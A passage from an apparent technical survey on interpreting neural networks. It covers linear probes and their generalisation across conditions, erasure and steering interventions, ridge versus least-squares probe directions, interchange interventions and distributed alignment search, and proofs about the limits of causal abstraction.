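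Correlation ignores errors in scale and offset, however. A probe on DINOv3's single summary vector for each image had an R² of −58.8 across styles. When Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the probe's output using half of the images in the new style, R² rose to 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other, against 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights. Some of the directions that encode position carry over between styles, but a probe that relies on them misses most of the variation in position.

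This test needs its own baseline with random weights, as results from two other networks show. For the image network CLIP, the correlation across styles was 0.34 with trained weights and 0.31 with random ones. ResNet-50 did better with random weights (0.46) than with trained ones (0.27). Both styles put each figure in the same part of the picture, so features that stay close to the pixels may transfer without any training.

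The other two kinds of change gave mixed results. On three sets of simple images, Kutluozen and colleagues left out half of the combinations of two variables in a checkerboard pattern. Scores barely fell for trained or random networks, probably because every missing combination had close neighbours among those that remained. On drawings of a single face, they restricted the range of one variable at a time. Probes extrapolated the size of the face with an R² of 0.96 on the trained network and 0.20 on the random one. They failed to extrapolate skin hue on either network, and did better on the random network for skin saturation.

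### Cross-condition generalisation in the brain

Neuroscientists have a standard version of this test, which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call *cross-condition generalisation performance* in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. It is a linear decoder's accuracy on experimental conditions left out of its training, averaged over the possible choices of left-out conditions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that ordinary cross-validation only requires the decoder to generalise to new trials of conditions it was trained on.

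Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in two monkeys that responded to four images by releasing a button or holding it down. The correct response and the reward for each image depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context switched without warning. After an image appeared, a linear decoder identified the context from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but it did no better than guessing on conditions left out of its training. In a neighbouring area, just before the image appeared, decoding was about as accurate on the conditions used in training, and it was still about 80% accurate on conditions left out.

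Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. If each condition produces an unrelated pattern of activity across hundreds of neurons, some flat boundary will separate almost any four conditions from the other four. But a boundary fitted to only some of the conditions won't predict which side the others fall on.

Bernardi and colleagues confirmed this with a network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and linear decoders could read all of them from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%. But only the decoders for the two trained splits did better than chance on digits left out of the decoders' training. An experimenter using ordinary decoding alone would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned 33 other variables that its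 training did not require.

When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for context was significantly lower, by 0.07 to 0.11 in the three brain areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy was also lower, by 0.05 to 0.07, but not significantly. The ordinary estimates were much noisier, so the contrast between the two measures is weaker than the difference in significance implies.

Other experiments changed the stimuli or the layout while keeping the task the same. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), one pair of colours signalled the two contexts, and a different pair later replaced it. By the end of learning, a decoder fitted to trials with one pair also worked on trials with the other. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2022) describes mice that solved the same kind of problem in layouts that put the ports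 they had to poke in different places. When decoders of prefrontal activity made errors in a new layout, they mostly confused events from the same stage of a trial. When decoders of hippocampal activity made errors, they mostly reported the same physical port as in the old layout, which shows that they had tracked the physical port.

Accuracy below chance is also informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports on people chasing prey in an on-screen game. The researchers trained a decoder to tell from neural activity whether the player was on the left or the right, then applied it to activity related to the prey. It was right 73% of the time for the prey that the player was chasing and 32% for the other prey. Reversing its answers for the other prey would make it right 68% of the time, so the activity did encode that prey's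 position, but in the opposite direction.

### Training that makes decoders transfer

The digit network suggests that a variable's decoder transfers when the network has had to report that variable. Johnston and Fusi (2023) found in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* that a network can also acquire variables it never reports directly. They scrambled five hidden variables into a representation with about 190 effective dimensions. Linear decoders fitted in one half of the hidden-variable space worked well there, but their performance collapsed in the other half.

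They then trained a second network on this scrambled input to answer several yes-or-no questions at once. Each question divided the five-dimensional space with a flat boundary at a random angle, and the network learned only which side each point was on. With 8 questions, linear classifiers fitted to its last hidden layer in one half of the space were more than 90% accurate in the other half. With 9 questions, linear regressions fitted in one half predicted the variables' values in the other with an r² above 0.8. Regression is the stricter test, since a classifier only has to put each point on the correct side. For example, a cut between 64 and 125 on CUBE's first coordinate separates hot boxes from cold ones perfectly, whatever their volume.

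How well a decoder transfers depends on the questions the network was trained to answer. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and assigned its cells to "yes" or "no" at random, the network did not develop a strongly transferable representation. Adding 45 such questions to 15 with flat boundaries reduced transfer only moderately.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, proved a version of this for networks that combine noisy observations over time. In their main experiment, a network received noisy, distorted readings of a point in a square and had to determine which side of several lines the point was on. A linear decoder fitted to data from three quarters of the square predicted positions in the remaining quarter with a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when it was fitted to data from all four.

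The proof rests on how the probability of a "yes" depends on distance. Write a line as c·x = b, where c is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Let μ be the average of t undistorted readings and σ the size of the noise. The best possible answer is then

p = Φ(√t (c·μ − b) / σ),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a normal distribution below each value. Since Φ is invertible, p reveals the distance c·μ − b from the line. Distances from two lines that are not parallel fix a point in the square, and in D dimensions it takes D boundaries at independent angles. A network that answers perfectly must therefore hold μ.

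A *linear* decoder can read μ because of how the last layer works. The network computes each p by passing a weighted sum of activations through an S-shaped function very close to Φ. The weighted sums must therefore be nearly proportional to the distances, so μ is nearly an affine function of the activations. Without noise, every answer would be 0 or 1 and contain no information about distance.

This result depends on the designer's choices. If the boundaries were flat in T³ and V, and the noise were added to T³, the same argument would favour CUBE over MIX.

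### Too many variables for the space

A decoder can fail on new combinations of variables even when the representation is a linear function of those variables. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study *superposition*, in which a network stores more variables than it has dimensions. This can work if only a few variables are nonzero at once.

For example, three variables z₁, z₂ and z₃ can each be stored along one of three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the variables are never negative and at most two are active at once, every point lies on an arrow or between two of them, and its position determines which variables are active and how large they are. But no single weighted sum of the point's coordinates gives z₁ everywhere. A linear probe for z₁ fitted where only z₁ and z₂ are active is exact there, but returns z₁ − z₃ where z₁ and z₃ are active.

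Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 variables. The task was to determine whether the first variable was above one half. In training, that variable was active only alongside variables from the first half of the list, and in testing only alongside variables from the second half. With up to 500 variables, linear probes were right 83% of the time on the new combinations. *Sparse coding*, which searches for the smallest set of active variables that explains each activation vector, reached 92% after learning the variables' directions from data. It reached about 97% when given the true directions, so the activations contained information that the linear probes failed to extract.

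*Sparse autoencoders*, networks often used to split activations into interpretable features, did no better than linear probes on the raw activations. Most of the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions, and replacing their fast one-pass encoder with a full search did not help much. Sparse coding also learned wrong directions when there were thousands of variables, and it then did worse than the linear probe.

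Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove what a representation must look like to pass a strict version of the test, for two-valued variables and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. Suppose that training on any permitted subset of the combinations produces a classifier that is right on all of them and gives the same probabilities whichever subset was used. The representation must then be a sum of one part per variable, and changing different variables must move it in directions at right angles to each other. A learner that stored T + V/2 and V + T/2 would violate the second condition, although least squares recovers T from it exactly. Uselis and colleagues found this structure to some extent in several image networks, and networks with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

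### Telling the decoder's failure from the learner's

When a frozen probe fails, the experimenter can fit a new one in the new conditions, and also a single probe to equal numbers of cases from both. The table gives the R² of each for T in the new conditions:

| Learner | Change of conditions | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | One probe for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIX | From T = V to independent T and V | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
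| CUBE | From levels 1–4 to levels 5–8 | −71 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Average absolute speed, squared and rescaled | From a bell curve to a single speed | −0.58 | 1 | 0.88 |
| T, but with 4 stored for anything hotter | From levels 1–4 to levels 5–8 | −5 | 0 | −0.35 |

Only the last learner has lost the temperature, T. The refitted probe recovers T from the other three, even though the frozen probe fails. The frozen probe fails on MIX because T − V is always zero in the original boxes, so those boxes don't determine the weight on T − V. Least squares with the smallest possible weights sets that weight to zero and predicts (T + V)/2. Once the data include boxes where T and V differ, a single probe works in both conditions.

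No single line fits both conditions for either CUBE or the learner that averages speeds. A plot of the stored values against T shows why. CUBE's points lie on one curve, while the other learner's points lie on two straight lines with different slopes.

If the refitted probe also fails, the variable may be missing, or it may be present in a form that a linear probe can't decode, as in superposition. A stronger probe can distinguish these cases if it is compared with the usual baselines. The new conditions also need to vary T independently of its correlates, or the refitted probe may rely on one of them instead of T.

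In SVG-World, probes fitted separately in each style were accurate, so the drop in accuracy across styles does not mean that DINOv3 loses the positions. Fitting a single probe to both styles would show whether one set of directions can work for both.

The experimenter should refit only the probe and leave the learner unchanged. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on simulated fluids and orbits. Linear probes on the frozen networks recovered quantities such as internal energy under new conditions, with correlations above 0.90. Adapting the networks to the test could reduce the correlation to about 0.05, making it look as though they had never learned the physics.

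## Information that is encoded but not used

A linear probe recovers the temperature T perfectly from UNREAD, under both old and new conditions. But no later layer uses the coordinate that holds T, so changing that coordinate does not change the output. Probes, similarity indices and matching scores cannot detect this because they measure only the representation. To find out whether a learner uses a variable, the experimenter has to *intervene*, which means changing part of the representation and running the rest of the network.

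### Three conditions for representing something

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns each into an experiment. A network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

The first condition only requires a probe that succeeds on held-out inputs. UNREAD meets it.

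The second is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The experimenter trains several successful probes of a plausible kind, such as small linear ones, and looks for a change to the activations that makes all their predictions about the property less certain. The change should leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly the same. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and the experimenter removes the information that the subject is singular. If the model used to give "is" a much higher probability than "are" and now gives them equal probability, it was using that information. If it switches to "was", the edit has damaged something else.

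The third condition is that correcting a wrong stored value should correct the errors it caused. With only 100 particles in a box at T = 4, the velocities may by chance be unusually spread out, so that a learner stores a temperature of 5 and overestimates the push on the piston. If the stored 5 caused the error, replacing it with 4 should correct the prediction. A simulation suits this test because the designer knows the true temperature. In UNREAD, correcting a wrong temperature would not change the prediction.

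### Erasing the variable

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from a language model's activations and watching how its predictions changed. If w is the vector of a linear probe's weights, one can remove what the probe reads by projecting the activations r onto the directions at right angles to w:

r̃ = r − (w·r) w / ‖w‖².

A second probe may still find the property in what is left after one projection, so the usual method, *iterative nullspace projection*, repeats the training and projection until no linear probe succeeds. Elazar and colleagues compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions, since any large deletion is likely to do some harm.

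On MIX, which stores T + V and T − V, one projection removes the temperature and keeps the volume, because it leaves V and −V. The learner that stores T + V/2 and V + T/2 needs two projections. The first leaves a single number proportional to 4T + 5V, from which a new probe still predicts T with an R² of 0.39. The second deletes that number, which also removes what was left of the volume. If the output then gets worse, the experimenter cannot tell whether losing the temperature or losing the volume was responsible.

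*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) discusses this problem of unintended changes and proposes two replacements. Mean projection deletes the direction in which the average activations move when the property changes. In the example, that direction is (1, ½), and deleting it leaves only V. LEACE makes the smallest change that removes all linearly readable information about the property.

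Linear erasure can also remove too little. Suppose COPY's later layers average the squared velocities and use the result. No linear probe can find T in the raw velocities, so linear erasure removes nothing, and the output stays the same even though it depends on T. Barez and colleagues point out that amnesic probing assumes that the property is decodable and that there is an effective way to erase it.

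### Shifting it and checking the result

The experimenter can also move the variable to a new value, as Li and Nanda did with the discs in Othello-GPT. The smallest change that raises a linear probe's reading by δ is

Δr = δ w / ‖w‖².

A designed world adds a precise standard for the outcome, because the designer can compute the correct output g for any temperature. The *intervention error* is the average of

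‖output after the shift − g(T + δ)‖².

For example, if the learner predicts the pressure of an ideal gas, changing T from 2 to 4 should double the predicted pressure. UNREAD would fail this test on any task whose correct output depends on T.

However, failure does not always show that the variable is unused. The best linear probe for CUBE rises by 0.0124 for each unit of T³, so raising its reading by 1 means adding about 81 to T³. This moves a box from T = 2 to T = 4.5, but moves a box at T = 7 only to T = 7.5. The output would be wrong in both cases even if the later layers used T³ perfectly.

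### The probe that decodes best and steers worst

Emneby and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They fitted ordinary least-squares probes and ridge probes, which penalise large weights, and chose the ridge penalty that gave the lowest intervention error. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions on the results of interventions instead of on decoding.

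Their first network was the transformer trained on Mess3, whose designed variable is the belief about three hidden states. They recorded its last activations before the output for every sequence of one to eight letters. They steered the activations from near each corner of the triangle of beliefs towards 496 target beliefs and compared the network's next-letter probabilities with the correct ones.

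| Network | Direction from | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.21 | 90° |
| Mess3 | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

On Mess3, the least-squares probe decoded the beliefs far more accurately than the ridge probe, even on held-out sequences, but its intervention error was about 100 times larger.

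A probe's weight on a principal component is the component's covariance with the target divided by the sum of the component's variance and λ/n, where λ is the penalty. Without the penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a very large weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny.

That covariance may be pure chance. If a component with standard deviation σ has nothing to do with a target of variance 1, their covariance in n examples is typically about σ/√n. The least-squares weight is then about

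(σ/√n) / σ² = 1/(σ√n),

which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty, the weight is at most about σ√n/λ, which shrinks along with σ. Suppose there are 8,000 examples, and compare an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 with a relevant one that has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Least squares gives them weights of about 1.1 and 0.25, so the irrelevant one dominates. With λ = 10,000, the weights are about 0.0001 and 0.19.

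Large weights on low-variance components make steering fail because Δr points along the weights and shrinks as they grow. Suppose a learner stores T with a small random error, of variance 0.1, in a coordinate that later layers read, and stores exactly T/1000 in a coordinate that they ignore. Least squares puts a weight of 1,000 on the ignored coordinate and none on the other, for a perfect R² of 1. Steering to raise this probe's reading by 1 moves only the ignored coordinate, by 0.001, so the output does not change. A ridge probe with λ/n = 0.01 has a lower R² of 0.98, but steering with it raises the coordinate that later layers read by 1.02, very close to the correct amount of 1.

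The covariance on Mess3 cannot be due to chance, because the data included every possible sequence of up to eight letters, weighted by its probability. Emneby and colleagues do not identify its source. They checked whether several components might together affect the output even if none does alone. Seven components held over 99.9% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, and using DAS, they found no direction among these seven that changed the output.

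The ridge probe's success on Mess3 shows that the network uses the directions the probe found, but not that those directions represent beliefs about the hidden state. They could instead represent next-letter probabilities, because beliefs and next-letter probabilities are affine functions of each other in this process, and the experimenters edited the activations just before the output.

### Birth years in Llama

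The second network was Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and the variable was a person's year of birth. Emneby and colleagues gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the activations at the end of the name in one layer. To intervene, they took the component along a chosen direction from one person's activations and put it into another's. The model should then predict the first person's decade of birth.

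Intervening along the least-squares direction left the squared error in decades at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge direction and DAS roughly halved the error, so even the best single direction gave only partial control.

Held-out data exposed the problem with the least-squares probe here, whereas on Mess3 only the intervention did. In a separate split, the least-squares probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 on the prompts used for fitting to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Because the scaled birth years had a variance of 1, the least-squares probe's R² fell from about 0.95 to 0.62, so roughly a third of its apparent accuracy came from fitting noise.

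A preference for high-variance directions does not seem enough to explain why the ridge probe works. On Llama, the probe largely ignored the component with the most variance, which varied about 6,700 times as much as the direction it chose. Raising the penalty too far also made the intervention error worse again. The probe's agreement with DAS is more striking because each ridge probe was fitted only to decode, and the interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen penalties.

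Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention error instead of decoding error. Their proof covers only the failure of least squares, so it doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will find the directions a network uses. The evidence that ridge probes do find them comes from two networks and from targets that vary continuously.

### Edits that do too little or too much

An intervention tests the use of T only if it changes T and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both requirements with *validation probes*, which they train on separate data. An edit's *completeness* is how closely the probe's answer about the target property matches the intended one. Its *selectivity* is how little the answers about other properties change. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, the gap between real and random labels,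 is a different quantity.) In formulas,

completeness = 1 − distance(answer after the edit, intended answer)

selectivity = 1 − distance(answer before, answer after) / (largest possible distance),

where the distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. The *reliability* of an edit is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2CS/(C + S). Doing nothing to the activations would be perfectly selective but would usually have low completeness, and therefore low reliability.

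Steering along a probe's direction can have poor selectivity even when the probe is perfect. For the learner that stores T + V/2 and V + T/2, the probe's weights for T are 4/3 and −2/3. Steering along this direction to raise the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.6 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.3 from the second. This raises the temperature by 1, as intended, but lowers the volume by 0.8. Adding 1 to the first coordinate and ½ to the second would have raised the temperature by 1 and left the volume unchanged. An experimenter who compared the output with the prediction for an unchanged volume might wrongly conclude that the learner did not use T properly.

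Canby and colleagues tested six methods on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The target was the number of the subject (singular or plural), and the property to preserve was the number of the other noun. The linear methods projected the information away or moved the activations across a linear probe's boundary. The nonlinear methods trained a probe with a hidden layer and nudged the activations, within a set limit, until it reported the opposite number. The table gives the best reliability of each kind in the last layer:

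| Language model | Best linear method | Best nonlinear method |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.75 | 0.95 |

With every method, stronger edits were more complete but less selective. Nonlinear methods were more reliable than linear ones in every layer of every model except the last three layers of BERT. The validation probes were also nonlinear, which might have favoured nonlinear methods, but linear validation probes gave very similar results.

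These scores still depend on what a probe can decode. In the learner with a quiet copy of T, moving the ignored coordinate by 0.001 would change a least-squares validation probe's temperature estimate by exactly 1. The edit would look complete, although it would have no effect on the later layers. However, more complete edits generally did more damage to the models' choice of verb, which suggests that the validation probes were using much the same information as the models.

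Completely removing a variable from one part of a network can leave a second copy elsewhere. Other components may also take over after the removal, as McGrath and colleagues found in language models. In either case, the output stays the same even though the network normally uses the part that was edited.

### States the network never visits

Projecting T out of MIX leaves the activations that a box at T = 0 would produce. The simulation never contains such a box, so a bad output may only show that the later layers were not trained on such activations. Replacing T with its average, 4.5, avoids extreme values, but the network may then compute its output as if every box were at exactly 4.5, rather than as if T were unknown.

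*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by steering only to beliefs inside the triangle. On Llama, they also copied values that other people's names had produced.

Copying values that really occur is not a complete safeguard, because the combination may be new. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. Given an input x, it computes

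h = (x, 0, x) and output = 2h₂ + h₃,

so the output always equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, meaning that it has the same value for every input.

Suppose x is a temperature, and an experimenter tries to make a box at 2 look like a box at 8 by copying over the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations change from (2, 0, 2) to (5, 3, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, as if that direction carried the temperature. But the copied difference comes from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and it changes the output only by activating h₂, which is normally zero, while h₃, the unit that actually carries the temperature, stays at 2.

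Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model can supply "Mary" when a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". Earlier work had shown that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant contribution from one feedforward layer. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to look for a direction in that layer.

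| What they copied from a sentence with the names in the other order | Reduction in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| The part that they cannot read | 0% |

Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while copying one direction nearly halved it. Neither part of the direction had much effect alone. The same comparison can help test for a dormant pathway, which is a less likely explanation if an intervention still works after the experimenter removes the part that later layers cannot read. A direction that DAS found in the *residual stream*, the running total to which all the layers add their results, passed this test. Its effect was 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

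Comparing the effect of copying part of the activations with the effect of copying all of them can reveal some of these cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if one divides the activations into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each one add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, copying along (1, 1, 0) and along h₃ each raises the output by 6, and copying along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 6, for a total of 6, the same as for the whole layer. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0), has the same effect as the whole layer, so this comparison would reveal the problem in GPT-2 but not in the small network.

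Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because their definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

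The three-unit network supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden units so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes the carrier and the other two become the unread and dormant pair, so which direction is "real" depends on the choice of axes. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. One could also argue that GPT-2's layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, but they find it implausible that nearly every such layer would contain a perfectly balanced pair. Even if the pair exists, a direction whose effect normally cancels does not explain how the network gets its answer.

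### Used but hard to decode

A learner can also use information that a linear probe cannot detect. The learner that uses a coin toss to encrypt whether a box is hot is one example, because no linear probe can read the answer from its two coordinates. If the next layer compares those coordinates, the output can depend entirely on whether the box is hot, yet linear erasure would remove nothing. Copying both coordinates from a hot box into a cold one would reveal the dependence.

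Emneby and colleagues cite *Causality ≠ decodability, and vice versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025), a study of object-counting image networks. As its title indicates, whether information can be decoded and whether it has a causal effect are separate questions, and neither implies the other. Emneby and colleagues' results on Llama include a milder case. The DAS direction controlled the predicted decade best, but a linear readout from it had an R² of only about 0.31 for the true birth year. The low R² may partly reflect Llama's mistakes, since a direction can encode the year the model will give even when that year is wrong.

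### Variables the task does not need

Harding's second condition depends on the task. If a learner only has to report the volume of a box, erasing the temperature should make no difference, even if the learner has recovered the temperature perfectly. An engineer could attach a new output layer to UNREAD and read T from it with a single weight, even though the old layers did not use T.

Sometimes a network uses encoded information only for outputs later than the one the experimenter measures. In the second process that Shai and colleagues studied, many different beliefs give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for the bits after it. Swapping two such beliefs should not change the next prediction, so the experimenter cannot tell from that prediction whether the network uses the difference between them in later ones.

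A learner may therefore have recovered a variable it doesn't use, but the lack of use removes one reason to expect recovery. Training doesn't directly reward encoding a variable that affects no output, so the variable may have been carried through from the input, as in COPY, or be just as readable in an untrained network. If a variable is far easier to read after training than before, training probably helped produce it, even if the final layers ignore it. That would support the "learn" part of Wentworth's "learn and use", but not the "use" part.

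A designer can at least work out beforehand whether the correct output depends on the temperature, T. If it does not, an unchanged output is not evidence about whether the learner has recovered T. The designer could add a task that requires T, such as predicting the force on the piston, and train again, but that would produce a different learner, since the first one's task did not require it to find T.

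## Swapping internal states to test a causal model of the learner

Erasing or shifting the temperature can show that a learner uses it, but not that the learner combines it with other variables in the way the designer has in mind. To test that, an experimenter first writes down a *high-level causal model*, which consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each one from those before it. For a learner that predicts the pressure of a gas, the model might compute T from the velocities and V from the positions, and then the pressure from T and V. The experimenter then checks whether the network behaves like this model when someone changes the network's internal states.

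It does if two procedures always agree. One can intervene on the network and then summarise the result, or summarise the network's state first and then make the matching intervention in the model. The gas itself gives a simple example. Doubling every particle's velocity and then computing the temperature gives 4T, and so does computing the temperature and then multiplying it by four. If τ is the map that summarises states and interventions, the requirement is

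τ(network after intervention i) = model after intervention τ(i).

When this holds, the model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a general form of this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction" and show that several published definitions are special cases of it.

### One swap, step by step

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the base, replaces some of its activations with those from the source, and compares the resulting output with what the causal model predicts for the same swap.

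A common test case is the task (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use a version with pictures to test whether children and animals can compare relations. The obvious high-level model computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then answers "yes" if the two results are the same.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this task. In a version of it for whole numbers from 0 to 9, the first layer has four units:

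max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The first two add up to the gap a between x₁ and x₂, and the last two add up to the gap b between x₃ and x₄. The later layers compute

score = |a − b| − 0.99 (a + b)

and answer "yes" if the score is zero or less. Here is a swap that copies the first two units:

| Run | Input | First-layer units | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Score | Answer |
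|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 3, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | Yes | No | 0.03 | No |
| Source | 2, 6, 5, 5 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | No | Yes | 0.04 | No |
| Base with the source's first two units | | 0, 4, 0, 3 | No | No | −5.93 | Yes |

After the swap, neither pair matches, so the causal model predicts "yes", and the network also outputs "yes". Both original answers were "no", so the network did not pass by repeating one of them.

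The result depends on which units the experimenter copies. Suppose they believed the second unit alone represents the left pair. With 6, 2, 5, 5 as the source, the gap appears in the first unit, so copying the second changes nothing. The network still outputs "no", while the causal model predicts "yes".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction, and it needs to be compared with chance. If half of all left pairs match, a random source agrees with the base on whether the left pair matches half the time, so a network that ignored the swap would score 50%.

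Suppose the experimenter wants to copy the temperature from a box of particles with T = 8 and V = 1 into one with T = 2 and V = 5. Copying CUBE's first coordinate changes (8, 5) to (512, 5), which is the state of a box with T = 8 and V = 5. Steering CUBE along a linear probe moved the temperature by the wrong amount, but copying works even if the experimenter doesn't know how the coordinate depends on temperature. Copying MIX's first coordinate changes (7, −3) to (9, −3), which is the state of a box with T = 3 and V = 6, so both variables are wrong. Copying never changes UNREAD's output. COPY passes if its later layers compute T and the experimenter copies all 10,000 velocities, although this transfers every microscopic detail along with the temperature.

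### Learning where the variables are

A change of axes fixes the problem with MIX. The sum and difference of its two coordinates, each divided by √2, are √2 T and √2 V. If the experimenter copies √2 T and then changes back to the original axes, MIX holds (13, 3), the correct state for T = 8 and V = 5.

Earlier methods tested groups of neurons one at a time and assumed that each variable has its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which avoids both the assumption and the group-by-group search. The paper illustrates the need for DAS with a two-unit network that computes "and" perfectly but fails the swap test until one rotates its axes by 20 degrees.

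DAS trains an alignment map A, usually a rotation, while the network stays fixed. The experimenter decides in advance how many of the new coordinates each high-level variable gets. If D is the matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, a swap produces the state

h_new = A⁻¹[(I − D) A h_base + D A h_source],

where I is the identity matrix. The high-level model supplies the correct output for this swap, and gradient descent adjusts A to make that output more probable. The experimenter then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

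Geiger and colleagues found an alignment with 100% accuracy on a network trained for the equality task, and another on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. For the language model, the high-level variable was whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the part of the representation that seemed to hold this relation into two smaller parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had stored the word identities from which the relation can be computed, not the relation itself, much as COPY stores the data from which temperature can be computed. They could not split the equality network's variables in this way. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at the place where the experimenter swaps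 it.

Swaps can also put a network into states that no input produces. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). Nearly every shape has this problem, except a rectangle lined up with the axes. A simulation's designer can get such a rectangle by varying T and V independently, so that every swapped combination also occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with three popular methods, including a version of DAS. They consider these states harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful when it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, penalizing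 unnatural states while training the alignment map brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. Some invertible map in each layer aligns them perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that five assumptions hold:

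1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

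Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the same is true of trained ones.

The construction uses a map under which each new coordinate alone identifies the network's state. Such a map exists because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. Each coordinate then determines the value of every high-level variable, so any of them can represent the left pair or the temperature.

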